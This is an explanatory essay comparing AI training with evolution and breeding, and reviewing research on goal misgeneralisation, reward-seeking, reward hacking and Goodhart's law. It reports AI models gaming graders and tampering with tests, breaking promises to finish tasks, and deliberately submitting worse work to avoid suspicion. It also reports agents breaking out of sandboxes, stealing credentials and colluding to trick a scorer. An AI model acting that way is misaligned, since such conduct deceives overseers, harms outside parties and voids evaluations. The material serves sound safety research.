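Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to AI training, but he draws a much less hopeful conclusion from comparing training to learning within a human lifetime. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he imagines a demigod, Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to have high inclusive fitness, so she gives them brains that learn, an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food and many other sensible drives. She watches some of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves.

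When Ev returns in 2025, she finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter, explore imaginary landscapes on screens, and take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. In Africa, her humans had behaved almost as though they wanted fitness, although none of them had heard of it. They have since invented things she never tested them with, so it now matters much more that they don't want fitness itself.

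Ev chose the drives on purpose and tested the result, as a programmer would, so Pope's objection about genes and brains doesn't apply to the story. The humans then changed their own surroundings. Byrnes expects the same from an AI that can come up with ideas, tell which ones work, and build on them without human help. In his January 2025 review, he thought released AIs could not do this to any appreciable degree, so their good behaviour was not yet evidence of how such an AI would behave.

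Sotala would reply that people still enjoy sweet food and sex, so Ev's design is working. Cannell would add that there are eight billion people. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, and several goals could have led her to design the same ancient humans. If people replaced their DNA with something sturdier, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on which goal she had. But he thinks she would be surprised in any case, and that programmers may be surprised too.

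A surprise isn't necessarily a disaster, however. Parents can't predict what their grandchildren will care about, yet most are content to leave the world to them. Byrnes mentions a similar approach as a possible way out, in which developers would try to give AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accept whatever those AIs came to want after learning and reflection. He doesn't think developers were training AIs this way by default.

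### Trainers can check their work

Developers can choose what a network learns from, put it in thousands of artificial situations, examine its internal workings, and retrain it if they find a problem. During evolution, nobody examined animals' brains to see what the animals wanted. Developers can also keep rewarding the same thing, whereas natural selection favoured dark moths in one century and pale ones in the next.

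Testing works well for failures that are common enough to turn up. If an agent misbehaves in one situation in a thousand, 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. But tests can include only situations that someone has thought of or can generate. A tester in Africa 100,000 years ago couldn't have checked how people would react to a video game.

For this reason, Byrnes doesn't expect tests before release to give much confidence. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He takes supervision after release more seriously, because Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years and no company has to do that with its AIs. If an AI discovers something that opens up new options, people can tell it what they think of those options before it acts.

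He doubts whether people will keep up. They may stop checking each step if they want an AI to run a company or do years of research in weeks. Mowshowitz makes the related point that reproduction has always, in a sense, supervised culture, because groups that had no children had to recruit members or die out, and celibate religious orders stayed small. This worked better when culture changed more slowly.

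Unlike Ev, developers who understand their networks could also try to find a network's own concept of the intended goal and make that concept what the network wants. Byrnes thinks such plans are not certain to fail, but he remains pessimistic because the goal would have to survive every later change in how the AI understands the world, and no human precedent shows whether it would.

Keeping the criterion fixed does little good if the criterion is slightly wrong. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training data may not distinguish between doing what is helpful and doing what makes people say you are helpful. If human raters reward both equally, training for longer won't separate them. Someone has to notice the difference and add cases where an action does one but not the other.

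### Breeding for docility

Farmers and dog breeders also use selection, and they often get the temperament they want. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the 2025 book, argues that training an AI for a task is more like breeding than like natural selection, because breeders and AI developers both shape the environment. Developers decide which texts a model sees, much as a breeder decides where puppies grow up and which ones breed.

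The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the comparison earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He imagines someone breeding humans to be friendly and "corrigible", meaning willing to let others correct them or switch them off. He thinks these people would quite likely have both traits across the range of things humans do now. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully supervised the breeding throughout, he thinks it would plausibly fail only once the humans being bred had abilities far beyond ours.

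In 1959 Soviet researchers began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and within a few decades most of the foxes were eager for human company. Breeding changes genes, as natural selection does, and each fox still has to learn about people during its own life. So a breeder can produce a particular disposition even when the animal's behavior also depends on learning. It probably matters more that tameness requires no difficult ideas. A fox needs to feel less fear when a person approaches, and selection can adjust fear easily. Breeding could not make foxes care about the fur industry's profits, because foxes can't understand what profits are.

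An AI's makers may want something between the two. Accepting correction, for example, is partly a simple disposition, but it also requires the AI to recognise correction in unfamiliar forms. A dog may come when its owner calls, but we can't infer from this what it would do if it could understand that he was planning to have it put down.

Breeders also select on behaviour, which can have several causes. Suppose a breeder keeps only dogs that never bite. Some of them like people, some are afraid of punishment, and some have never met anyone weaker than themselves. Their puppies inherit a mixture of these motives. A breeder can separate the motives with better tests, such as leaving a dog with a small child under close watch. But an animal that understood the breeding programme might behave well because it wanted to have puppies, much as Carlsmith's schemers behave well in training to serve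 their own goals.

Breeding therefore weakens the claim that selecting for friendliness will almost certainly fail. But it provides little evidence about agents that become cleverer than the people who select them, because no breeder has ever dealt with one.

### Learning what "helpful" means before the rewards start

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will produce drives for the same reason evolution did. Squirrels have an urge to bury nuts because their ancestors had to survive the winter before any of them could plan for it. Such urges can be crude. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored visible leaks that people had made silent.

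According to the supplement, gradient descent also favours whatever improves the score soonest and builds on what is already in the network. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a future superintelligence to pass through a squirrel-like stage and keep some of the drives it acquires there. They compare people who train AIs to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because these people reward behaviour without knowing what produces it.

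Yudkowsky and Soares use flattery as their example from current AI. Developers often rewarded language models for answers that people liked, and some models kept praising users who were losing touch with reality. In their reading, the models have a drive to flatter that works like the squirrel's urge to bury nuts. But if the raters preferred flattering answers, the models may have learned what the training rewarded. That would be a failure of outer alignment, which the human comparison doesn't cover. Researchers need experiments that distinguish between these explanations before they can count flattery as a brittle proxy.

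Language models also learn in a different order from squirrels. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, and only later reward it for being helpful or honest. That writing includes many descriptions of people helping each other, along with court judgments and arguments about ethics. Our ancestors, by contrast, had no concept of inclusive fitness, and Pope concludes that evolution could never have made them value it, because selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary.

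In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that learning human concepts so early makes those concepts more likely to shape what an AI wants. He acknowledges that an AI can know what honesty is without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a network can learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

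A model that has the concept of helpfulness before reward training starts doesn't have to form it during that training. This removes one obstacle, the one that best explains why people lack a wish for fitness. But a model trained on a lot of text also has many other concepts, such as pleasing someone or seeming helpful to a person who is checking. Acting on any of these might earn a high score for a while, so the rewards still have to favour helpfulness over the others.

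Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (2025) criticizes the 2025 book but agrees with it that developers can't reliably get what they train for, because trained systems are too complex to predict. It argues that, for the same reason, a superintelligence would struggle to predict complex systems such as living cells, wars or elections, and would have to run slow experiments like everyone else. This objection is about how much power a misaligned AI could gain, so it doesn't weaken the comparison with evolution.

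### How much can one species tell us?

Even if training were exactly like evolution, humans would be a single case. Suppose someone starts out thinking that every failure rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and then sees one selection process fail. Their best estimate of the failure rate rises from 50% to about 67%. They should still see a 25% chance that the rate is below 50%, and only a 19% chance that it is above 90%. One failure is therefore far from enough to show that developers will "almost certainly" fail.

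It isn't clear that other species add to the count of failures, because that depends on whether we judge animals by what they want or by what they do. Kulveit says evolution kept the brains of every species except humans mostly aligned with it. Their behaviour fits that claim, but their wants don't, since squirrels want nuts and not descendants, just as people want other things.

Pope thinks the human case should barely change anyone's expectations about AI. He compares evolution to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing from this because they were never going to use landmines. Mowshowitz replies that if such a firm had dominated the market, that would tell us something about how far to trust car makers. He also argues that if humans had turned out to pursue fitness deliberately, everyone would have taken it as good news about AI,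 so the opposite finding must be bad news.

Both can be right, because the less likely humans were to value fitness, the less we learn from finding that they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that selection processes in general tend to produce agents with goals other than what was selected for, and a 50% chance that it depends on the details. Suppose also that humans had a 0.1% chance of coming to value fitness if the tendency is general, and only a 2% chance if it depends on the details, because their ancestors had no concept of fitness. Finding that humans valued fitness would have cut the probability of a general tendency from 50% to about 5%. Finding that they don't raises it only to 50.5%.

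If humans would instead have had an even chance of valuing fitness when the details decide the outcome, the same observation raises the probability to 67%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether evolution could have given people a wish for fitness. The obstacles to attaching a wish to a learned concept suggest evolution had little chance of doing so, which supports Pope's view that humans are weak evidence about the failure rate.

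Byrnes separates the uses of the comparison in much the same way. He is willing to cite evolution as an existence proof or to illustrate a claim about learning processes in general, but not to predict how a particular kind of AI training will turn out.

| Difference | As evidence of how often training fails | As an illustration | As proof that selection can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes build a learner, while training adjusts the network | Much weaker | Misleading if it treats modern people as trained in the past | Unaffected |
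| Trainers can test and correct | Weaker while people can keep up | Best suited to agents that nobody supervises | Unaffected |
| Breeders can select for docility | Weaker within the range that they test | Still useful for showing that one behaviour can have several motives | Unaffected |
| Language models learn human concepts first | Much weaker | Doesn't fit, because our ancestors lacked the concept of fitness | Unaffected |

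The last column is about selection processes in general. For gradient descent in particular, people who refuse to press Pope's button are a closer precedent than people who use condoms, because their brains learned by changing their own connections, as a neural network does in training.

AI training should be a better source of evidence about failure rates than either comparison. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, the optimist Simplicia objects that developers train networks for specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. That record is evidence against the idea that training never instils what it rewards. But success on familiar tasks doesn't show which goal a network has learned, so researchers have to test the network in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions.

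## What do trained AI systems pursue when the training signal and the intended goal come apart?

Researchers first ran such tests on agents that play simple video games, and have since moved on to language models.

### A coin in an unexpected place

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

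The reward matched what the researchers wanted, so this was purely a failure of inner alignment. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the moved coin. The trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent can get it just by heading there. The trained agent may have got the coin more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

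Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agent still learned the intended goal and went for coins anywhere in a level, including in positions that had never occurred in training.

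The problem was harder to fix in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and after training it ran to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Training with the cheese placed at random in a small area around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and developers may not know in advance which features to vary.

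In their other tests, agents learned other proxies. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, much like the agent in Hubinger's thought experiment that seeks red things instead of doors. Another agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In a new maze with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

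An agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward. The second part predicted the most reward beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Neither part had learned the intended goal of getting the coin. The part that predicted reward had learned to value the wall, and the part that chose actions had learned to go right.

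### The goal, a proxy or the score

These game agents had no information about being trained. A language model learns about AI training from text before it receives its first reward, and it may infer that a grader, usually an automated program, is scoring its answers. It can therefore pursue the score itself, which a CoinRun agent can't.

| What the agent pursues | A game agent | A coding model | The closest human case |
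|---|---|---|---|
| The specified goal | Goes to the coin | Writes a program that does what the user needs | None, because evolution had no designer |
| A proxy | Runs to the right | Gets the visible tests to pass | Wants sex, status or a few children |
| The score | Would need a concept of reward | Does whatever it thinks the grader rewards | Wants fitness as such |

Researchers call a model of the last kind a reward-seeker. It is hard to detect because it behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. All three coding models would pass a well-designed test, so a developer who saw only the results couldn't tell them apart.

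### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research found a way to tell whether a model pursues the training signal or the intended goal. They gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and observed whether the models' behaviour changed.

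One of their tests relies on the choice programmers have in Python between single and double quotation marks around text. The researchers train one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers describing a world where the grader prefers single quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers double. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then give both copies ordinary coding tasks. If the first copy uses single quotes much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference.

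The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so a model can't imitate what it has read. Stating the preference in the prompt would be easier, but models may recognise that as a test. When the researchers tried it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code in the user's style.

It is also important that the documents name two parties with opposite wishes. An early version gave only one party's preference, in the form of an invented European law on coding style, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership would want it to obey the law. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes users like that style too.

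Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training seems to have only partly reversed this.

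The researchers then tested four copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved from early to late in a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, the leadership or the invented law. The copies' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later copies were just better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks but small or uncertain in others.

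Another experiment involved honesty instead of style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task. One set of documents says the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other says the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
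|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late copy broke its promise about 87% of the time. Believing that finishing the task earned rewards had little effect on this rate. But when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept the promise, even though it also believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. It therefore wasn't being honest out of obedience to its developer. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

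A model that aims to satisfy its grader is the closest known counterpart to a person who wants fitness for its own sake, and this aim appeared within one training run. The human case would not have led anyone to expect this. But the obstacles that kept evolution from producing a desire for fitness are mostly absent in training, because the model already has the concept of a grader and gets feedback after every task. Satisfying the grader also earns reward in every kind of training task, so training can repeatedly strengthen the habit.

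However, the o3 copies were not the finished product. Sensitivity to the grader can also have several causes. A model may seek approval for its own sake or, like Carlsmith's schemers, in order to pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that current models probably try to please the grader without ulterior motives.

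*Demand characteristics* instead compares language models to people in psychology experiments, who often do what they think the experimenter expects. Before this training begins, models have already been exposed to a lot of text about how developers train and test them. On this account, they have no inherent drive towards reward. That fits the early copy of o3, whose honesty depended fairly little on the grader. The late copy had been exposed to much the same text, so training must have changed how it used that information.

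Saying that a model pursues "the score" is also imprecise. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. Suppose one model wants a high score on its current task, while another wants developers to keep it and run many copies of it. Both will usually try to score well. But if cheating would earn extra points today and get the model withdrawn next week, only the first model has a reason to cheat. The second is arguably more like a person who wants to spread their genes.

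### What models learn from cheating

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended, for example by causing a failing test to be skipped. If a model learned only a few tricks, developers could look for them. It would be more worrying if learning to cheat also changed the model's goals.

In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported training a model on synthetic documents and on real coding environments from the company's own training, where it learned to cheat. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding tests, as *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises. It cooperated with malicious people, committed sabotage, and pretended to share its developers' aims.

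Later results are mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with openly available models, which consistently learned to cheat but developed the wider problems less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* reports that one model that learned only from rewards cheated without becoming severely misaligned. The effect of cheating therefore seems to depend on the model and on what else it learns.

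Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, ran a much larger version of this experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's largest, in 80 environments they knew allowed cheating. They think this plausibly approximates what might have happened if Anthropic had made no serious effort to prevent cheating in its normal training.

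In simulated security tests, the resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox (the sealed-off system where it was supposed to work), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get the answers. It sometimes did this after describing the targets as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire for the grader's approval or a high score. The version from before this training never launched an unauthorised attack.

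But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved in tests with no clear grader and no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond its current task. They conclude that it pursues reward only on the task it has been given. That makes it unlike the ambitious schemer that some writers fear, but it still attacks people's computers to get a better score.

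Højmark and colleagues studied models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, measuring how far the models' beliefs about the grader changed their choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list. After the training, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat made both models more responsive to the grader, even on a choice of style that gave them no way to cheat.

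### Cheating outside the laboratory's experiments

Models also cheat when nobody has deliberately trained them to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, describes coding agents that write the expected answers straight into their programs or tamper with the tests. Some ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

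METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating (METR, 2026). According to Højmark and colleagues, METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

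Other examples come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and behaviour. The card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos describes a model that got the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was thinking about the person or program that would judge it, since it would have had no reason to do this if it only wanted to solve the problem.

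In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents worked together for days to trick their test's scorer into accepting cheats, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Some misbehaviour looks more like pursuit of a proxy goal than pursuit of the score itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a rate of about 1 in 400 in coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' real work. This rate covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or making up research results. OpenAI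 partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task".

An overeager model and a reward-seeker may both ignore a restriction to get a program working. They should differ when the user says that finishing no longer matters but the model believes a grader will still reward finishing, because only the reward-seeker then has a reason to continue. Incident reports seldom include such a comparison, so readers usually can't tell from them which motive was responsible.

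### When the intended goal carries over, and when developers can repair it

Training can also instil a goal that carries over to new situations. The agent that saw coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level pursued coins everywhere. Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership in simulated workplaces where documents gave the parties' conflicting wishes. The model later favoured the leadership's preferences in all four sets of coding tasks, even though it now had to remember those preferences from earlier reading.

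Developers can also change how a model interprets its rewards. MacDiarmid's team found three remedies that worked for their cheating model: preventing it from cheating, giving it more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. Cheating is then no longer disobedience, so rewarding it is less likely to teach the model to disobey in general. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial solution that can have unwanted effects.

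This remedy requires a model that can understand an explanation. A CoinRun agent can't be told that the coin is what matters, and our ancestors evolved without being told what was selected for. A language model can learn different lessons from the same behaviour and the same reward, depending on how it interprets what it is doing.

AI systems can now do some of the work of fixing alignment failures. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had asked Claude to devise further training to fix ten kinds of failure, including deceiving users, flattering them, and obeying prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Claude proposed methods and training data, tested them, and used the results to improve them.

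Claude found fixes for all ten failures without a serious loss of ability. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method for deception closed 85% of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect score, while human researchers' methods closed 20%. For example, with Claude's method, a model that originally passed 60% of the deception tests would pass 94%. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen while developing them, in long simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large.

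Zhang, Sleight and Benton had earlier built an automated system that reduced flattery, political bias and susceptibility to one kind of rule-evading prompt (*A3*, 2026). Both projects are evidence that a learned bad disposition need not be permanent, and an animal breeder would need generations to make a similar change.

These projects worked on failures that researchers already knew about and could measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten partly because public tests for them existed. A model might pass more honesty tests because it has learned that graders reward honesty, without caring about honesty any more than before. Claude probably hadn't only memorised answers, since some of the tests were new to it, but a reward-seeker could pass those too if it recognised them as tests. Højmark and colleagues point to early evidence that safety training carries over less well when a model is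 more aware of its graders.

Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. After several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported an improvement and attributed it, with some supporting evidence, to changes in the training environments. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

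### What can behaviour show about a goal?

Behaviour is evidence for a goal only if other goals would have led to different behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be honest or a reward-seeker. An honest model would keep its promises 95% of the time, whatever the grader rewards. A reward-seeker would behave like the late copy of o3, keeping its promises 91% of the time if it thinks the grader rewards honesty and 13% if it thinks the grader rewards finishing.

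The developer runs one test, and the model keeps its promise. If the model thought the grader rewarded honesty, this result raises the chance that it is honest only from 50% to 51%. If it thought the grader rewarded finishing, the chance rises to 88%. Ten runs in which the model thought the grader rewarded honesty would raise the chance only to about 61%, even if they were independent.

A test also distinguishes only between the goals its designers have thought of. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't simply pursuing coins, but it might have been heading for the wall. The test with the permeable wall showed that it was going right instead. An agent can also fail without pursuing any other goal. Langosco and colleagues check for this by comparing how well two explanations fit an agent's path, that it was heading for some place or that it was only reacting to what was in front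 of it. In a small grid world, the probability that the agent was heading for some place was above 99.9% for one that walked to the wrong square and about 7% for one that wandered. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

A language model's written reasoning can help show what the model is pursuing, whereas game agents produce no written reasoning. The late copy of o3 sometimes wrote that it would break its promise because the tests would then pass. But such passages are an incomplete record. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 copies wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

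Researchers can also look inside the network. In about 5% of a sample of training tasks, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, researchers found the internal activity that represented the grader and suppressed it during tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been helping it to score well. This is stronger evidence about what the model wants than a transcript, but a model can use information about a grader without wanting the grader's approval, just as a student who wants to learn chemistry may still check what will be in the exam.

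## If a designed agent shares its specified goal only in part, what follows?

Most people want children and care deeply about them, so what people want still overlaps with what selection favoured. A designed agent might share its specified goal to a similar extent, and its makers would then need to know whether a partial match is good enough.

Nate Soares thinks people often confuse this with the question of whether humans maximise fitness. He separates three claims:

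- Humans do not literally pursue inclusive fitness, and they regularly give some of it up for other things.
- If an AI's goals included what is good only in the way that human goals include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
- AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe out of kindness.

Soares endorses all three, but he expects only the first to be uncontroversial. The second requires an argument about what happens when an agent with partly matching wants becomes much more powerful.

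### Why small differences might grow

Soares argues that the best option by any standard is often an extreme one, and that standards that agree about ordinary cases tend to disagree about extremes. On the savannah, people who loved their children also spread their genes, but as people gain more options, they can do one without the other.

In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that whenever a new technology has given people more of what they like, such as sex without pregnancy, people have accepted it. More power hasn't brought people's behaviour closer to what selection favoured either, since most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. They expect future technology to widen the gap, for example by replacing DNA altogether. They think an AI that valued friendliness as people value fitness would eventually invent the equivalent of birth control for friendliness.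 For example, if training made an AI enjoy grateful messages from the people it helps, it would no longer need those people once it could write programs that send such messages all day.

Soares accepts that humans haven't let natural selection down, since it never wanted anything, but doesn't find this reassuring. An AI might likewise decide that human wishes are too inconsistent to count as clear goals, and it might not care about them anyway.

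How bad a partial match looks also depends on whether we compare the outcome with the present or with what was possible, as in the dispute over whether humanity's eight billion people count as a success. An AI might make people ten times better off than today while using 99.9% of the available resources on something worthless. Many people would gladly accept that future, though it would fall far short of what could have been achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a less generous version, in which AIs that care a tiny bit about people keep a few of them on a small preserve. They call it a very bad plan and expect the real outcome to be worse.

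### How much does an imperfect proxy cost?

Part of Soares's argument can be tested with arithmetic. Suppose an agent chooses among a million plans by a proxy for the goal its makers intended. Scores on the proxy and the goal both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the correlation between them is 0.9. If we measure both in standard deviations above the average, and the two are jointly normal, then

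E[G | M = m] = ρ m

where M is a plan's proxy score, G is its score on the goal, ρ is the correlation, and E stands for the average. The best of a million plans by the proxy scores about 4.9, so on average it scores 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4, on the goal.

| Number of plans | Proxy score of the chosen plan | Its average score on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 4.4 |
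| 1 billion | 6.1 | 5.5 |

A plan that scores 4.4 on the goal is better than all but about five in a million. As the agent gets more plans to choose from, the gap between the two columns grows slowly, but the makers keep getting more of what they want. Under these assumptions, a slightly wrong goal is a minor problem even when the agent searches very hard.

The result depends on how the errors are distributed. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the goal plus an error. They prove that if the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, meaning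 that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, this correlation can become negative, in which case choosing more strictly by the measure makes the outcome worse.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains why the tails matter. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values that are at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above it. Extreme scores from error alone are so rare that the winning plan usually has a moderately large error and a good deal of real quality. With heavy tails, the winning plan's score usually comes almost entirely from either error or real quality.

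For example, suppose a test measures 999,999 plans perfectly but gives one plan 100 extra points by mistake. Across all one million plans, the correlation between the test and the goal is still about 0.995. But the agent will choose the plan with the mistaken score, which on average is no better than a plan picked at random. This result is far worse than those in the table, even though the correlation is higher.

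As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be unwise to select more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Choosing by the measure remains useful despite heavy tails if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the benign case.

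A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that a random plan isn't a catastrophe, because it is no worse than not choosing at all. One of the post's authors replies that a random plan is harmless if the agent can barely affect anything, but one from a superintelligence could irreversibly put the world in a random state.

### New options that break the correlation

Contraception added new choices that satisfied people's drives without producing children, though it didn't make their old choices less accurate. To change the table of plans in the same way, suppose the agent invents 1,000 new plans that each score 6 on the proxy and 0 on the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal across all the plans falls only from 0.90 to about 0.88, so a researcher who checked it might notice nothing wrong. But the agent will now almost certainly choose one of the new plans, and the average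 score on the goal drops from 4.4 to 0.

Another commenter on the Goodhart post thinks this is the more realistic danger, because a proxy's errors are rarely independent of the goal. Smiling faces usually belong to happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people.

Evidence from AI training supports the same conclusion. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examined reward models, the networks that stand in for human raters during training, and found that their errors had light tails, meaning that extreme errors were very rare. If the errors were also independent of quality, training harder on the reward model's score should have kept improving the answers, but earlier research had found that beyond some point it made them worse. The paper suggests that the errors depend on quality, so answers with the most undeserved points also tend to be ones people dislike.

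Such dependence between the goal and the error can do damage even without heavy tails. In one of the paper's examples, the measure is perfect for very good and very bad options but has large, normally distributed errors for those within one standard deviation of average. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre options whose errors happened to raise their scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also finds that the outcome depends on how the goal and the error are linked, as well as on their tails.

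An agent can also change the conditions under which the proxy worked. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm whose recommendations change what its user likes. Pursuing the proxy can become harmful even in this simple setting. A test on fixed past data would miss the harm because the algorithm's recommendations can't change that data.

An agent that picks the best of several thousand delivery routes is probably close to the bell-curve case, because the routes are all similar. A more capable agent that can invent things, persuade its judges or write its own software is more likely to face new options that break the correlation. For such an agent, a correlation of 0.9 in training is weak evidence of what it will do later. But the harm comes from particular options, so developers can reduce it by finding those options first or by keeping the agent from using them.

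### Would people pass the same test?

In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the argument about extremes to people. Utilitarians and religious believers mostly agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't rob the poor. But an all-powerful utilitarian might fill the universe with creatures in constant bliss, while an all-powerful believer might fill it with worshippers. Each might find the other's universe nearly worthless. If any small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, most people are as dangerous to each other as a misaligned AI would be, and a person whose values change slightly after reading a book is a danger to their former self.

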